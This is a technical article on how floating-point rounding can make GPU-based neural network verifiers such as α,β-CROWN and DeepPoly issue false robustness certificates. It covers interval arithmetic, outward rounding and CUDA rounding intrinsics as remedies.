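# Directed rounding and interval arithmetic in GPU-accelerated bound propagation

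## How rounding can make a computed bound wrong

Bound propagation is a method for proving that a neural network meets a requirement on every input in some region. A program called a verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the network's outputs. If the lower bound on an output is above zero, the verifier certifies that the output is positive everywhere in the region. Verifiers do this arithmetic in floating point, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), and rounding can make a computed lower bound slightly higher than the true minimum. If the true minimum is slightly negative but the computed bound is positive, the verifier issues a false certificate.

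### What a robustness verifier proves

The usual requirement is robustness to small changes in the input. A network that classifies an image correctly may assign it another class after a change too small for a person to notice. The verifier takes an input x₀, such as a photograph, and a radius ε, and considers the box of all inputs whose every coordinate lies within ε of the matching coordinate of x₀. The network picks the class with the highest score, so robustness means that the correct class's score minus every other class's score stays positive throughout the box. Subtracting two rows of the last weight matrix gives each difference as a single output f, and the verifier must determine whether the minimum of f over the box is positive.

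Trying every input is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that for MNIST's handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and only two permitted values for each, there are 2^784 images. Computing the exact minimum is NP-complete for networks built on ReLU, the function max(0, z), and exact methods work only on small networks. Bound propagation instead computes a number that provably does not exceed the minimum.

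If that lower bound is positive, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a verification process as sound if its user can always trust the answer "yes". A lower bound that is too high is therefore a much more serious error than one that is too low, because it can lead the verifier to certify a false property, while one that is too low can only prevent it from certifying a true one.

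### Enclosing lines and back-substitution

Later GPU tools follow the pattern set by two verifiers, CROWN and DeepPoly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh and colleagues introduced DeepPoly shortly afterwards. The two use equivalent relaxations but describe them in different terms. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) groups both under one strategy, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) treats DeepPoly and the full version of CROWN as equally precise.

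These networks alternate affine layers, which compute z = Wx + b, with ReLU layers. Affine layers need no approximation, but ReLU has a kink at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. This is called a linear relaxation. The verifier chooses the lines using bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that it has already computed for the ReLU's input.

| Bounds on z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
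| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| l < 0 < u | α·z, with α between 0 and 1 | u/(u − l)·(z − l) |

In the last row, the upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN and DeepPoly both use either α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. That area is ½·u·(u − l) for α = 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for α = 1, so both methods use 0 when u < −l and 1 when u > −l. When u = −l, CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0. Using both lower lines together would enclose ReLU more tightly, but Singh and colleagues allow only one per neuron because with two, the number of constraints grows exponentially as the verifier combines them.

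Next comes back-substitution. Take a network with three affine layers:

f(x) = W₃·ReLU(W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The verifier starts from the output, where f is a linear function of the last ReLU layer. It replaces each ReLU by one of its two lines, which makes f's bound a linear function of the layer before, and repeats this until only the input x remains. The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines the line. Under a positive coefficient the lower line makes the sum smaller; under a negative coefficient the upper line does. The result is a chain of matrix products:

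f(x) ≥ W₃·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁·x + c, for every x in the box

c = b₃ + W₃·(D₂b₂ + t₂) + W₃·D₂·W₂·(D₁b₁ + t₁)

The diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the chosen lines, and the vectors t₁ and t₂ hold their intercepts. The intercept is zero for a lower line and −u·l/(u − l) for the chord. Swapping the roles of the lower line and the chord gives the upper bound.

What remains is to turn a linear function a·x + c into one number, the step called concretization. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient tells which side of the box to take. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, a solver that carries bound propagation over to general optimization problems, write it as

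minimum = c + Σⱼ min{aⱼ·lowⱼ, aⱼ·highⱼ}

where lowⱼ and highⱼ are the ends of the box in coordinate j. For a box of radius ε around x₀ this equals a·x₀ − ε·Σⱼ|aⱼ| + c. Other shapes of region change only the middle term. If the region is a ball in the p-norm, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the same formula with the q-norm of a in place of Σⱼ|aⱼ|, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

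The lines in the table require l and u for every hidden neuron, so the verifier runs the whole procedure from each hidden layer in turn before it reaches the output. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give the computational complexity as O(m²n³). Their implementation took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons. Nearly all of the work is matrix products, with one row for each neuron being bounded, so it suits a GPU well.

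In a small example network from Singh and colleagues, back-substitution lowers an upper bound from 4 to 3. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, which both range over [−2, 2]. Their ReLU outputs x₅ and x₆ therefore satisfy 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5·x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5·x₄ + 1, and each lies in [0, 2]. The next layer computes x₇ = x₅ + x₆. Adding the ranges of x₅ and x₆ gives an upper bound of 4. Substituting their linear upper bounds instead gives x₇ ≤ 0.5·x₃ + 0.5·x₄ + 2. The x₂ terms in x₃ and x₄ cancel, which leaves x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

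At the output, the two class scores range over [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, and from them alone the first score minus the second could be as low as −1. Back-substituting the difference itself gives [1, 4], so the first class always wins.

All the numbers in that network are exact in binary, so no rounding occurs. With the weights of a real network, rounding is usually unavoidable. Back-substitution gives tight bounds because large terms cancel, but the rounding errors in those terms remain and can be large relative to the result.

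### Floating-point numbers and their rounding

A floating-point number has the form s·2^e, with a fixed number of bits for the significand s and for the exponent e. Single precision stores 23 bits of significand and 8 of exponent, and double precision stores 52 and 11. Both use one more bit for the sign. The significand of an ordinary number also has a leading 1 that the format does not store, so the working precision p is 24 bits in single precision and 53 in double. Most real numbers fall between two representable ones, including 0.1 and 0.2, as Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*.

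The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, called the unit in the last place or ulp, grows with the size of the numbers. In single precision, it grows from 2^-23 (about 0.00000012) just above 1 to 2 just above 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 has no single-precision representation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this to show how much the format matters. Worked from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The order of the terms also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

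When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the hardware rounds it to one of them. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines four main rounding directions: to the nearest number (with ties going to the neighbour whose last bit is zero), toward zero, toward −∞ and toward +∞. Rounding to nearest is the default. The directed roundings that matter for bounds are toward −∞, which never gives a number above the exact result, and toward +∞, which never gives one below it.

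For rounding to nearest there is a simple error model, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adopts as well:

computed result = exact result·(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

The unit roundoff u = 2^-p is 2^-11 in half precision, 2^-24 in single and 2^-53 in double. The model holds only if no result overflows. Very small products and quotients also need an absolute error term, equal to half the smallest positive number in the format, because the relative bound fails near zero. Directed rounding can be off by nearly one ulp instead of half an ulp, so its relative error can reach about 2u.

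A rounding error of 2^-24 is relative to the result of one operation, not to the final answer. If large terms sum to nearly zero, the accumulated error can easily exceed the answer.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic deals with this by computing with pairs of numbers. Instead of an unknown exact value, the program holds an interval [a, b] that contains it, and every operation returns an interval that contains all possible results:

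[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b]·[c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Multiplying two intervals requires taking the minimum and maximum of the four endpoint products, because negative factors reverse the order. For [−2, 3]·[−1, 4] the products are 2, −8, −3 and 12, so the answer is [−8, 12]. Multiplying only the lower ends would give 2 as the lower bound, above the true minimum of −8. In floating point, the program rounds the lower end toward −∞ and the upper end toward +∞ at each step, which is called outward rounding. Without shortcuts, one interval product then takes eight multiplications, four in each rounding direction. If one factor is a single number, such as a network weight, its sign determines which end of the other interval gives each bound, so two multiplications are enough.

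Intervals widen even without rounding, because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. For x in [0, 1], it gives x − x the range [−1, 1], though the answer is always 0. The upper bound in the small network above is 4 instead of 3 for the same reason.

To compute bounds that are both valid and tight, a verifier therefore keeps back-substitution and uses intervals for the *coefficients*. Singh and colleagues propose this remedy because DeepPoly's transformations, as they describe them, are sound in real arithmetic but unsound in floating point unless the implementation handles rounding. Each slope and intercept becomes an interval, usually a very narrow one, whose width reflects only rounding. The sign rule then needs a third case for coefficients whose intervals contain zero. Because the sign of such a coefficient is uncertain, the verifier cannot determine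 which line is safe to substitute, so it uses neither and multiplies the coefficient by the neuron's bounds [l, u] instead. The resulting bound is still valid but somewhat less tight.

### A false proof in three digits

Decimal arithmetic with three significant digits makes the failure easy to follow. Suppose that back-substitution has produced the linear lower bound 1.25·x₁ + 1.25·x₂ − 1.13·x₃, and that the box has 0.813 as the lower end for x₁ and x₂ and 1.80 as the upper end for x₃. Concretization picks those ends by the signs of the coefficients and has to compute

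1.25·0.813 + 1.25·0.813 − 1.13·1.80

| Step | Exact value | Rounded to nearest | Outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25·0.813 | 1.01625 | 1.02 | [1.01, 1.02] |
| Sum of the two equal products | 2.0325 | 2.04 | [2.02, 2.04] |
| 1.13·1.80 | 2.034 | 2.03 | [2.03, 2.04] |
| Sum minus 1.13·1.80 | −0.0015 | 0.01 | [−0.02, 0.01] |

Rounding to nearest gives +0.01. A verifier that uses this number certifies that f is positive, although the exact bound is negative and doesn't prove that. Each step is as accurate as three digits permit. The addition and subtraction are exact, so the whole error comes from rounding the products. Two were rounded up by 0.00375 each, and the one being subtracted was rounded down by 0.004. These errors add up to 0.0115, more than seven times the size of the exact bound.

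Outward rounding gives [−0.02, 0.01], which contains the exact value. Because the lower bound is negative, the verifier does not issue the certificate. That lower bound is 2.02 − 2.04, since interval subtraction gets the lower bound by subtracting the upper bound of the third product.

Rounding can make a bound wrong in steps other than the final sum. For example, the chord of a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 0.5 has slope and intercept 1/3, which three-digit arithmetic rounds to 0.333. At z = 0.5 the rounded line is at 0.4995, below the ReLU's output of 0.5, so it is no longer a valid upper bound on the function, and every bound computed from it inherits the error. The problem is worse for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Singh and colleagues report that their computed upper line frequently crosses the curve when the perturbation is small, and DeepPoly checks for this and uses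 constant bounds instead.

Rounding can also make the verifier use the wrong row of the ReLU table. If the true minimum of z is slightly negative but the computed l is zero, the verifier replaces ReLU by the line z. For negative z, that line is below the ReLU's output, so the upper bound is wrong.

### The verifier's rounding and the network's rounding

The discussion so far has treated the network as a function on real numbers and considered rounding only in the verifier. In use, the network also runs in floating point. For robustness certification, Murray distinguishes rounding in the verifier's computation from rounding in the network's execution. This section is about the first, but the second limits what a certificate guarantees, and a tool may well account for only one of them.

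Murray gives an example of a tool that avoids rounding in its own computation but does not account for rounding in the network's. Tobler and colleagues built a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It bounds how fast the network's scores can change with the input instead of using bound propagation, but the same point applies to both methods. Murray searched for pairs of nearby inputs that refute its certificates when the network runs in single precision, and found them for all three image classifiers tested, though at tiny radii, between about 4·10^-8 and 2·10^-6. When the same networks ran in half precision, which is coarser, the radii rose to between 4·10^-4 and 9·10^-3.

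Murray's search found no refutation among the ordinary test images at the radii used in practice for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. This is some reassurance, but the search is incomplete and the result depends on the weights. Murray next added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier, along with an output bias that cancels it in real arithmetic. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, the search found another image within the radius that the single-precision network classifies differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The network's own rounding therefore looks like a minor worry for ordinary networks at practical radii, but it is a serious one for networks from untrusted sources.

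Careful interval arithmetic in the verifier does not close this gap automatically, because the order of a sum matters. For example, evaluating 1000 − 1000 + 4 from left to right in three-digit interval arithmetic gives [4, 4], the exact real-number sum. A device that starts with 1000 + 4 rounds the result to 1000, subtracts 1000 and returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, interval evaluation in any order encloses the exact sum, but for some inputs and orders it misses a value that the deployed network can produce. If the device always adds in one known order, and the verifier follows that order with the device's precision and rounding rules, the interval does enclose the network's floating-point result. A later section describes networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit the gap.

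A verifier may control rounding in only part of its own computation. According to its documentation, *ERAN*, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly, is sound under floating-point arithmetic except for the linear-programming solver that two of its analyses call. PyRAT, another verifier, controls rounding on the CPU, but its GPU version loses the soundness guarantee because it runs on the PyTorch library, which offers no such control. Tsao and Talbot tried both versions on nine small test problems with a limit of five minutes each. The GPU version reported two networks as safe that have counterexamples. The CPU version finished only one problem, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time spent repeatedly switching rounding modes. Because it timed out on both problems that the GPU version got wrong, the comparison shows that the GPU version can return wrong answers but not that rounding caused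 them.

### Three techniques and what they cost

There are three broad ways to keep a computed bound valid, and the three-digit example is small enough to try them all.

Outward rounding replaces each number with an interval and, at every step, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, as in the table. Each intermediate interval contains the exact value, so nobody has to analyse how rounding errors accumulate.

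The error-margin method leaves the ordinary computation unchanged, then subtracts a proven upper bound on the total rounding error from the result. The example has five operations, each with a result below 10, where half an ulp is at most 0.005, so the total error is at most 0.025. Subtracting that from 0.01 gives −0.015, a valid lower bound that is slightly better here than the −0.02 from outward rounding. GEAR applies such margins to ordinary double-precision sums.

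Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, which reduces the risk of a wrong bound but doesn't remove it. With six digits, every step of the example is exact and the answer is −0.0015. Going from single to double precision divides the unit roundoff by 2^29, roughly 540 million, but 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 still comes out as 0 in double precision. Without a margin or outward rounding, the result is a more accurate estimate, not a proof. Exact fractions would remove rounding entirely, but Murray found that computing a network's sensitivity that way is prohibitively slow for larger networks.

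Each technique takes more time, uses more memory or loosens the bound. Storing two endpoints for each coefficient instead of one number doubles the memory, as does using double precision instead of single. The extra operations take time. Müller and colleagues report that floating-point soundness doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations in GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that rounds outward throughout. The loss of tightness is harder to predict because it depends on how close the true minimum is to zero and how much the errors grow through the layers.

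Replacing 1.80 with 1.79 in the example shows that loss. The exact value becomes +0.0098, and the property is true. Outward rounding gives a lower bound of 2.02 − 2.03 = −0.01, and subtracting the margin gives 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, so neither method certifies the property, although six-digit arithmetic does.

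## α,β-CROWN: bound propagation with ordinary rounding

α,β-CROWN is the most widely used GPU verifier, and it does not round outward. It computes its bounds with PyTorch, a general machine-learning library whose operations round to the nearest number, so the errors described in the previous section can all occur in it.

α,β-CROWN extends CROWN, which sets the slope α of each lower ReLU line by a fixed rule. The tool instead adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to raise the lower bound. If the bound is still inconclusive, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into subproblems, bounds each one separately, and splits again wherever the bound is not positive. A split either cuts the input box in two or fixes the sign of one ReLU's input. When a split fixes a sign, the tool includes that constraint in the bound through a non-negative multiplier β.

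α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library introduced in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, auto_LiRPA is the core library of α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

### One CROWN pass

In auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, a CROWN pass takes only a few lines of Python. The user wraps an ordinary PyTorch network and its input in two auto_LiRPA objects, sets the radius and calls `compute_bounds` with the method set to "backward", which runs CROWN's back-substitution. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithm. The table lists its steps for a lower bound and the rounding that would keep each step valid.

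| Step | Computation | Rounding that keeps the lower bound valid |
|---|---|---|
| Input box | x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε | Lower ends down, upper ends up |
| ReLU's upper line | slope u/(u − l), intercept −l·u/(u − l) | Any slope, with an intercept rounded up to fit it |
| Backward products | coefficients times slopes, then times W | No single direction works |
| Bias sum | running total of biases and intercepts, each times its coefficient | Down |
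| Concretization | a⁺·low + a⁻·high + c | Down |
| Final test | bound > 0 | None, since comparing two numbers is exact |

Here a⁺ holds the positive coefficients, with zeros elsewhere, and a⁻ holds the negative ones. α,β-CROWN uses rounding to nearest throughout.

Rounding error can enter when the input box is computed, before the verifier starts. CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, part of a toolkit that passes trained networks to α,β-CROWN, computes x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε in floating point and writes the results to a file as the ends of the box. For x₀ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 in single precision, the lower end is about 0.400000006, so the verifier doesn't check the real numbers between 0.4 and that value. This doesn't matter for a network that accepts only single-precision inputs, because no single-precision number lies in the gap. However, a claim about all real inputs would leave this tiny interval unverified.

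**The backward products.** At each ReLU layer the verifier multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the line that its sign selects, and then multiplies the result by the weight matrix of the layer before. Suppose that the exact coefficient on a neuron's output z is a and the computed one is â. Then

a·z = â·z + (a − â)·z

The verifier picks the correct line for â·z, even if rounding has changed the sign of the coefficient, but it leaves out the last term, (a − â)·z. If this term is negative, the computed bound can be too high, and the possible error grows with the size of z. Neurons with large outputs therefore need accurate coefficients.

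Rounding every coefficient down doesn't solve this, because it is safe only when z is never negative. That is true of ReLU outputs, but the next coefficients multiply ReLU inputs, which can have either sign. Singh and colleagues' remedy is therefore to store an interval for each coefficient.

**The bias sum.** The algorithm keeps one running total for the constant part of the bound. It starts at the output and adds each layer's contribution on the way back to the input. Large biases can cancel in this total and take a small but decisive term with them. A network with one neuron per layer is enough to show it:

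f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 2^24) − 1) − 2^24

On the box [0.5, 0.75], both ReLUs receive positive inputs, so f(x) is x − 1, which lies between −0.5 and −0.25. The verifier replaces both ReLUs with the identity, and every coefficient is 1. Its running total starts at −2^24. Adding −1 should give −2^24 − 1, but single precision cannot represent that number, so the total rounds back to −2^24. Adding the first layer's 2^24 then gives 0 instead of −1. Concretization adds the smallest x, which is 0.5, so the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.5 and wrongly certifies that f is positive on the box.

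The computation used no relaxation, and all the coefficients were exact. The certificate is also false for the network run in single precision, which returns −1 for every input in the box.

**Concretization.** The last sum has one product for each input coordinate, or 3,072 for a colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset. An implementation can use the midpoint and half-width of the box instead of its two ends. This formula is equivalent in real arithmetic, but computing the midpoint and half-width also involves rounding, and the resulting box may be slightly smaller than the original.

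Since the verifier repeats this pass to bound every hidden layer, errors in early layers affect later ones through l and u.

### A ReLU line that stays valid after rounding

The upper line of ReLU is the easiest part of the pass to repair. Li and colleagues give its slope as s = u/(u − l) and its intercept as −s·l. If the computed slope is ŝ and the intercept is −ŝ·l, the line's height at z = u is ŝ·(u − l). This height is less than u if rounding made ŝ smaller than the exact slope, so the line cuts below ReLU. At z = l, the height should be zero, but it is negative if the intercept rounds down.

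The repair is to accept ŝ as it is and choose an intercept t that suits it. The line has to clear ReLU at both ends of the interval:

ŝ·l + t ≥ 0 and ŝ·u + t ≥ u

Solving for t gives two lower limits, −ŝ·l and (1 − ŝ)·u. The program computes both with upward rounding and takes the larger:

t = max( up(−ŝ·l), up(up(1 − ŝ)·u) )

Two points are enough because ReLU is convex. Between l and u, it never rises above the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), so a line on or above the chord at both ends is on or above ReLU everywhere in between.

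In the previous section's example, l = −1, u = 0.5 and arithmetic keeps three digits, so the slope 1/3 rounds to 0.333. The left end requires an intercept t ≥ 0.333, and the right end requires t ≥ 0.667·0.5 = 0.3335, which rounds up to 0.334. At z = 0.5, the repaired line has height 0.1665 + 0.334 = 0.5005, just above ReLU's 0.5, whereas the line with ordinary rounding had height 0.4995. The bound remains valid even if the slope is badly wrong. With ŝ = 0.4, the intercept becomes 0.4 and the line reaches 0.6 at the right end, which only makes the bound looser.

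GPUs can do the upward rounding directly. NVIDIA's *Double Precision Intrinsics* lists separate functions for adding two numbers with rounding up, down, toward zero and to nearest. They work only in device code, which runs on the GPU itself, so a PyTorch user would have to write a custom routine. Within PyTorch, the user can instead round to nearest and then step up to the next floating-point number with `torch.nextafter`. A result rounded to nearest is off by at most half the gap between neighbours, so the next number up can't be below the exact value. Either way, the repair takes a few operations per neuron, far fewer than the matrix products.

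The lower line α·z has no intercept and is valid for every α between 0 and 1, so the stored α needs no correction. Inaccuracy in gradient descent doesn't make the bound invalid as long as α stays in that range and β is non-negative. Rounding matters when the program evaluates the bound for the chosen α and β, which is why GEAR, discussed in a later section, recomputes some of its bounds rigorously.

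A repaired line is guaranteed to bound ReLU only on the interval it was built for. If z can exceed the computed u by a small η, ReLU rises by η beyond u while the line rises by only ŝ·η, so the line may again be too low. A sound pass therefore needs valid l and u as well as valid relaxations. Error margins on the bounds alone, which Zhou and colleagues add to GEAR's concretizations, are not enough, because they compute GEAR's relaxations in ordinary double precision without outward rounding.

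### Thousands of subproblems, each tested against zero

Branch-and-bound makes rounding errors matter more. In a single CROWN pass, the lines are usually loose enough that the computed bound lies well below the true minimum, and a rounding error smaller than that gap leaves the bound valid. Splitting shrinks the boxes, so the lines fit more closely and the gap narrows.

Suppose the true minimum of f is −10^-9, so the property is false. In exact arithmetic, splitting can never certify it, because the box that contains the minimum always has a negative lower bound. In floating point, the computed bound for that box approaches −10^-9 as the box shrinks. Once it is close enough, an upward rounding error of 2·10^-9 makes it positive, and the tool discards the box as verified.

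A single wrongly certified subproblem makes the whole certificate false. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, and it reports success once it has certified all of them. It stops working on each one as soon as the computed bound is high enough to certify it, so many of the bounds it relies on may be only slightly positive.

The search for good slopes also introduces a bias. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library saves the bounds from the best iteration by default. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, gives defaults of 100 iterations before branching and 50 during it. In exact arithmetic, every iteration gives a valid lower bound, so the highest is valid too. But computed bounds contain rounding errors, and choosing the highest favours iterations whose errors happened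 to go up. Once the slopes have settled and successive bounds differ only in their last digits, the choice depends mostly on rounding.

The tool splits a box by cutting an edge at its midpoint and using that number as the upper end of one half and the lower end of the other. Splitting therefore does not itself create a gap, even if the midpoint is slightly off.

α,β-CROWN also has a partial safeguard against false certificates. Before computing any bounds, it normally runs an attack, a gradient-based search for an input that violates the property. The attack would immediately refute the one-neuron example above, because every input in the box is a counterexample. In MathWorks' example with 20 images of digits, the tool finds violations for 13, certifies 4 with a plain CROWN pass and leaves 3 undecided. A false certificate gets through only if the attack misses the violation and the bound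 is wrong. This is most likely when the violation is tiny or confined to a very small region. Murray recounts how Jia and Rinard obtained false certificates from complete verifiers, which leave no slack, by looking for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. In their case, the rounding occurred in the network's execution.

auto_LiRPA's stopping test compares the lowest bound with a threshold the user can specify. A positive threshold would give some protection against rounding error, and one larger than the total error would make the test safe, but the user would still need to prove how large that error can be. Such a margin is different from the tolerances in some α,β-CROWN specifications. In one control example, Li and colleagues test whether a quantity is below 10^-6 instead of below zero, because the quantity reaches zero at the system's resting point. That tolerance makes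 the property easier to certify, whereas a rounding margin makes it harder.

### Single precision, TF32 and the double-precision option

α,β-CROWN works in single precision by default, as PyTorch does. Its configuration has an option called `double_fp`, normally off, that switches the computation to double precision. The option's help text recommends GPUs with good double-precision support and names NVIDIA's P100, V100, A100 and H100 and AMD's MI50 and MI100. These are data-centre cards. Double-precision arithmetic is much slower on most consumer cards, and the next section gives the figures.

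People who use the tool through another program may not see this option. MathWorks documents settings for the random seed, batch sizes, learning rates and branching rules, but not for precision. One setting selects deterministic algorithms, which are slower but make results easier to reproduce. Reproducibility helps with finding errors, but if a deterministic program rounds a bound too high, repeating the run will produce the same error.

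PyTorch can also compute at less than single precision while still storing numbers in single precision. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, it can run single-precision matrix products in a mode called TF32, which rounds each input to 11 significant bits, multiplies, and adds the products in roughly single precision. Since version 1.12, PyTorch has turned TF32 off by default for ordinary matrix products but left it on for convolutions, which make up most of the layers in image networks.

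TF32 would be a poor choice for bound propagation. In a sum of 1,000 products, each about 1 in size, rounding errors that all go the same way can add up to about 10^-10 in double precision, 0.06 in single precision and 1 with TF32. Errors usually partly cancel and stay far below these limits, but a verifier has to allow for the worst case. α,β-CROWN turns TF32 off at startup for both matrix products and convolutions. A script that calls auto_LiRPA directly skips that startup code, so whoever writes it has to check the setting.

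These figures are a strong practical argument for double precision. If a computed bound is 0.1 and the errors are likely to be around 10^-12, the certificate is almost certainly right. But "almost certainly" rests on an estimate. For a sum of n products, the standard worst-case error is roughly

n·u·Σᵢ|aᵢ·wᵢ|

and double precision changes only u. The sum of absolute values depends on the network and can be arbitrarily large compared with the result. To turn the formula into a proof, the verifier would have to compute this quantity, rounded up, for every product in every layer, and follow its effect through to the output. The `double_fp` option does none of this.

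The one-neuron network shows the difference. Replace 2^24 by 2^53:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 2^53) − 1) − 2^53

Double precision cannot represent −2^53 − 1 exactly, so the running total again loses the −1, and the computed lower bound is again 0.5 instead of −0.5. Single precision represents all three biases exactly, so an ordinary single-precision model file can store this network. Comparing single- and double-precision runs of the verifier wouldn't reveal the error either, because both give 0.5.

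Ordinary networks don't have biases of 2^53, and their rounding errors are far smaller. Even so, Murray searched for inputs that refute exact-arithmetic certificates and found them even for double-precision networks, at radii between 10^-16 and 5·10^-15. Those errors arose in the network's execution and have no practical importance at such radii. Murray argues that they are harmless because of the particular network, and that a verifier that assumes real arithmetic never checks whether this is so.

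### Is α,β-CROWN sound?

Published assessments of α,β-CROWN and related methods seem to conflict on soundness. Müller and colleagues call CROWN-IBP, a related tool, unsound in floating point. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network's execution and in their own computation. Szász and colleagues, however, class β-CROWN, the tool's branch-and-bound method, as sound for the real-number network.

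CROWN-IBP computes its hidden-layer bounds with interval arithmetic and uses back-substitution only from the output. It and α,β-CROWN are separate programs, so a verdict on the floating-point soundness of one doesn't automatically apply to the other, but the reason behind the verdict on CROWN-IBP does apply to α,β-CROWN. Müller and colleagues hold that floating-point soundness requires outward rounding in every operation, which rules out the standard libraries for matrix products. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* lists CROWN-IBP as a PyTorch implementation, and α,β-CROWN also runs on PyTorch, which relies on such libraries.

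The classification by Szász and colleagues is correct for the *method*. Li and colleagues state a theorem that the completed backward pass gives a linear lower bound on the true function over the box. Its formulas contain no rounding terms, and the tutorial describes the problems as being over real arithmetic. If every operation were exact, a certificate would hold for the real-number network. The distinction between the method and its rounded implementation matters less for the question Szász and colleagues were asking, which was whether a verifier's guarantee is about the real-number network or the deployed one.

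Murray's description is the accurate one for the program that people run. α,β-CROWN turns TF32 off and offers double precision. Both make rounding errors smaller, but neither bounds them, and ordinary PyTorch operations don't round outward. A certificate from α,β-CROWN therefore depends on the unproved assumption that the rounding error in each final bound is smaller than the bound itself. Even claims about the real-number network depend on this assumption, and claims about its floating-point execution also need an argument about the network's own rounding.

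Murray's judgment is based on how α,β-CROWN computes, not on tests of it. The only other verifier in Murray's experiments was ERAN, so they don't show how often α,β-CROWN is wrong. There is some evidence that a certifier's own rounding can matter in practice. Jin and colleagues, whom Murray cites, showed that it can make certified radii larger than their exact values, and they found adversarial examples between the exact and certified radii. A later section covers how β-CROWN performs on networks designed to exploit floating-point arithmetic.

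## What rounding control GPUs and their libraries offer

Outward rounding needs hardware that can round down or up on request. NVIDIA and AMD GPUs can do this for individual additions and multiplications, but most of their matrix units can't. The standard libraries, which do nearly all the arithmetic in a PyTorch verifier, don't let the user choose the rounding direction.

### Who chooses the direction

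On an x86 CPU, a program normally sets the rounding direction in a control register, usually through the C function `fesetround`, and later operations round that way until the program changes it. An interval addition needs one sum rounded down and another rounded up, so a simple implementation switches twice per addition. Tsao and Talbot attribute PyRAT's slowness on the CPU to this kind of switching.

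Most of the switching is avoidable, because rounding down is the same as negating, rounding up and negating back:

down(a + b) = −up((−a) + (−b))

A program that stores each lower end with its sign flipped can set the processor to round up once and leave it there.

NVIDIA's GPUs have no such setting. As NVIDIA explains in a white paper on floating point, each instruction carries its own rounding direction. In CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for GPU programs, an ordinary `a + b` rounds to nearest. For another direction, the programmer calls a function whose suffix names it: `_rd` for down, `_ru` for up, `_rz` for toward zero. `__fadd_rd` adds in single precision and `__dadd_rd` in double, so an interval addition in double precision takes two calls:

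lower = __dadd_rd(a_low, b_low)

upper = __dadd_ru(a_high, b_high)

The functions `__fmaf_rd` (single) and `__fma_rd` (double) compute a multiply-add, a·b + c, and round once at the end. This *fused* form gives tighter bounds than a separate multiplication and addition. The white paper's example is x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, computed with five significant digits. The square is 1.00160064, so the exact answer is 0.00160064. Rounding the square down to 1.0016 and then subtracting 1 gives 0.0016, while the fused operation subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0016006. The compiler often fuses ordinary multiplications and additions automatically, but NVIDIA guarantees that it never does so with `__dadd_rd`, so an interval program has to call the fused function explicitly.

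The compiler's fast mode can undo directed rounding because it replaces subnormal single-precision results, those smaller than about 10^-38 in magnitude, with zero. A lower bound of −10^-40 would become 0, which is too high. An interval program should use the default mode, which keeps subnormal numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs have no status flags for overflow, so the program must check for infinities itself.

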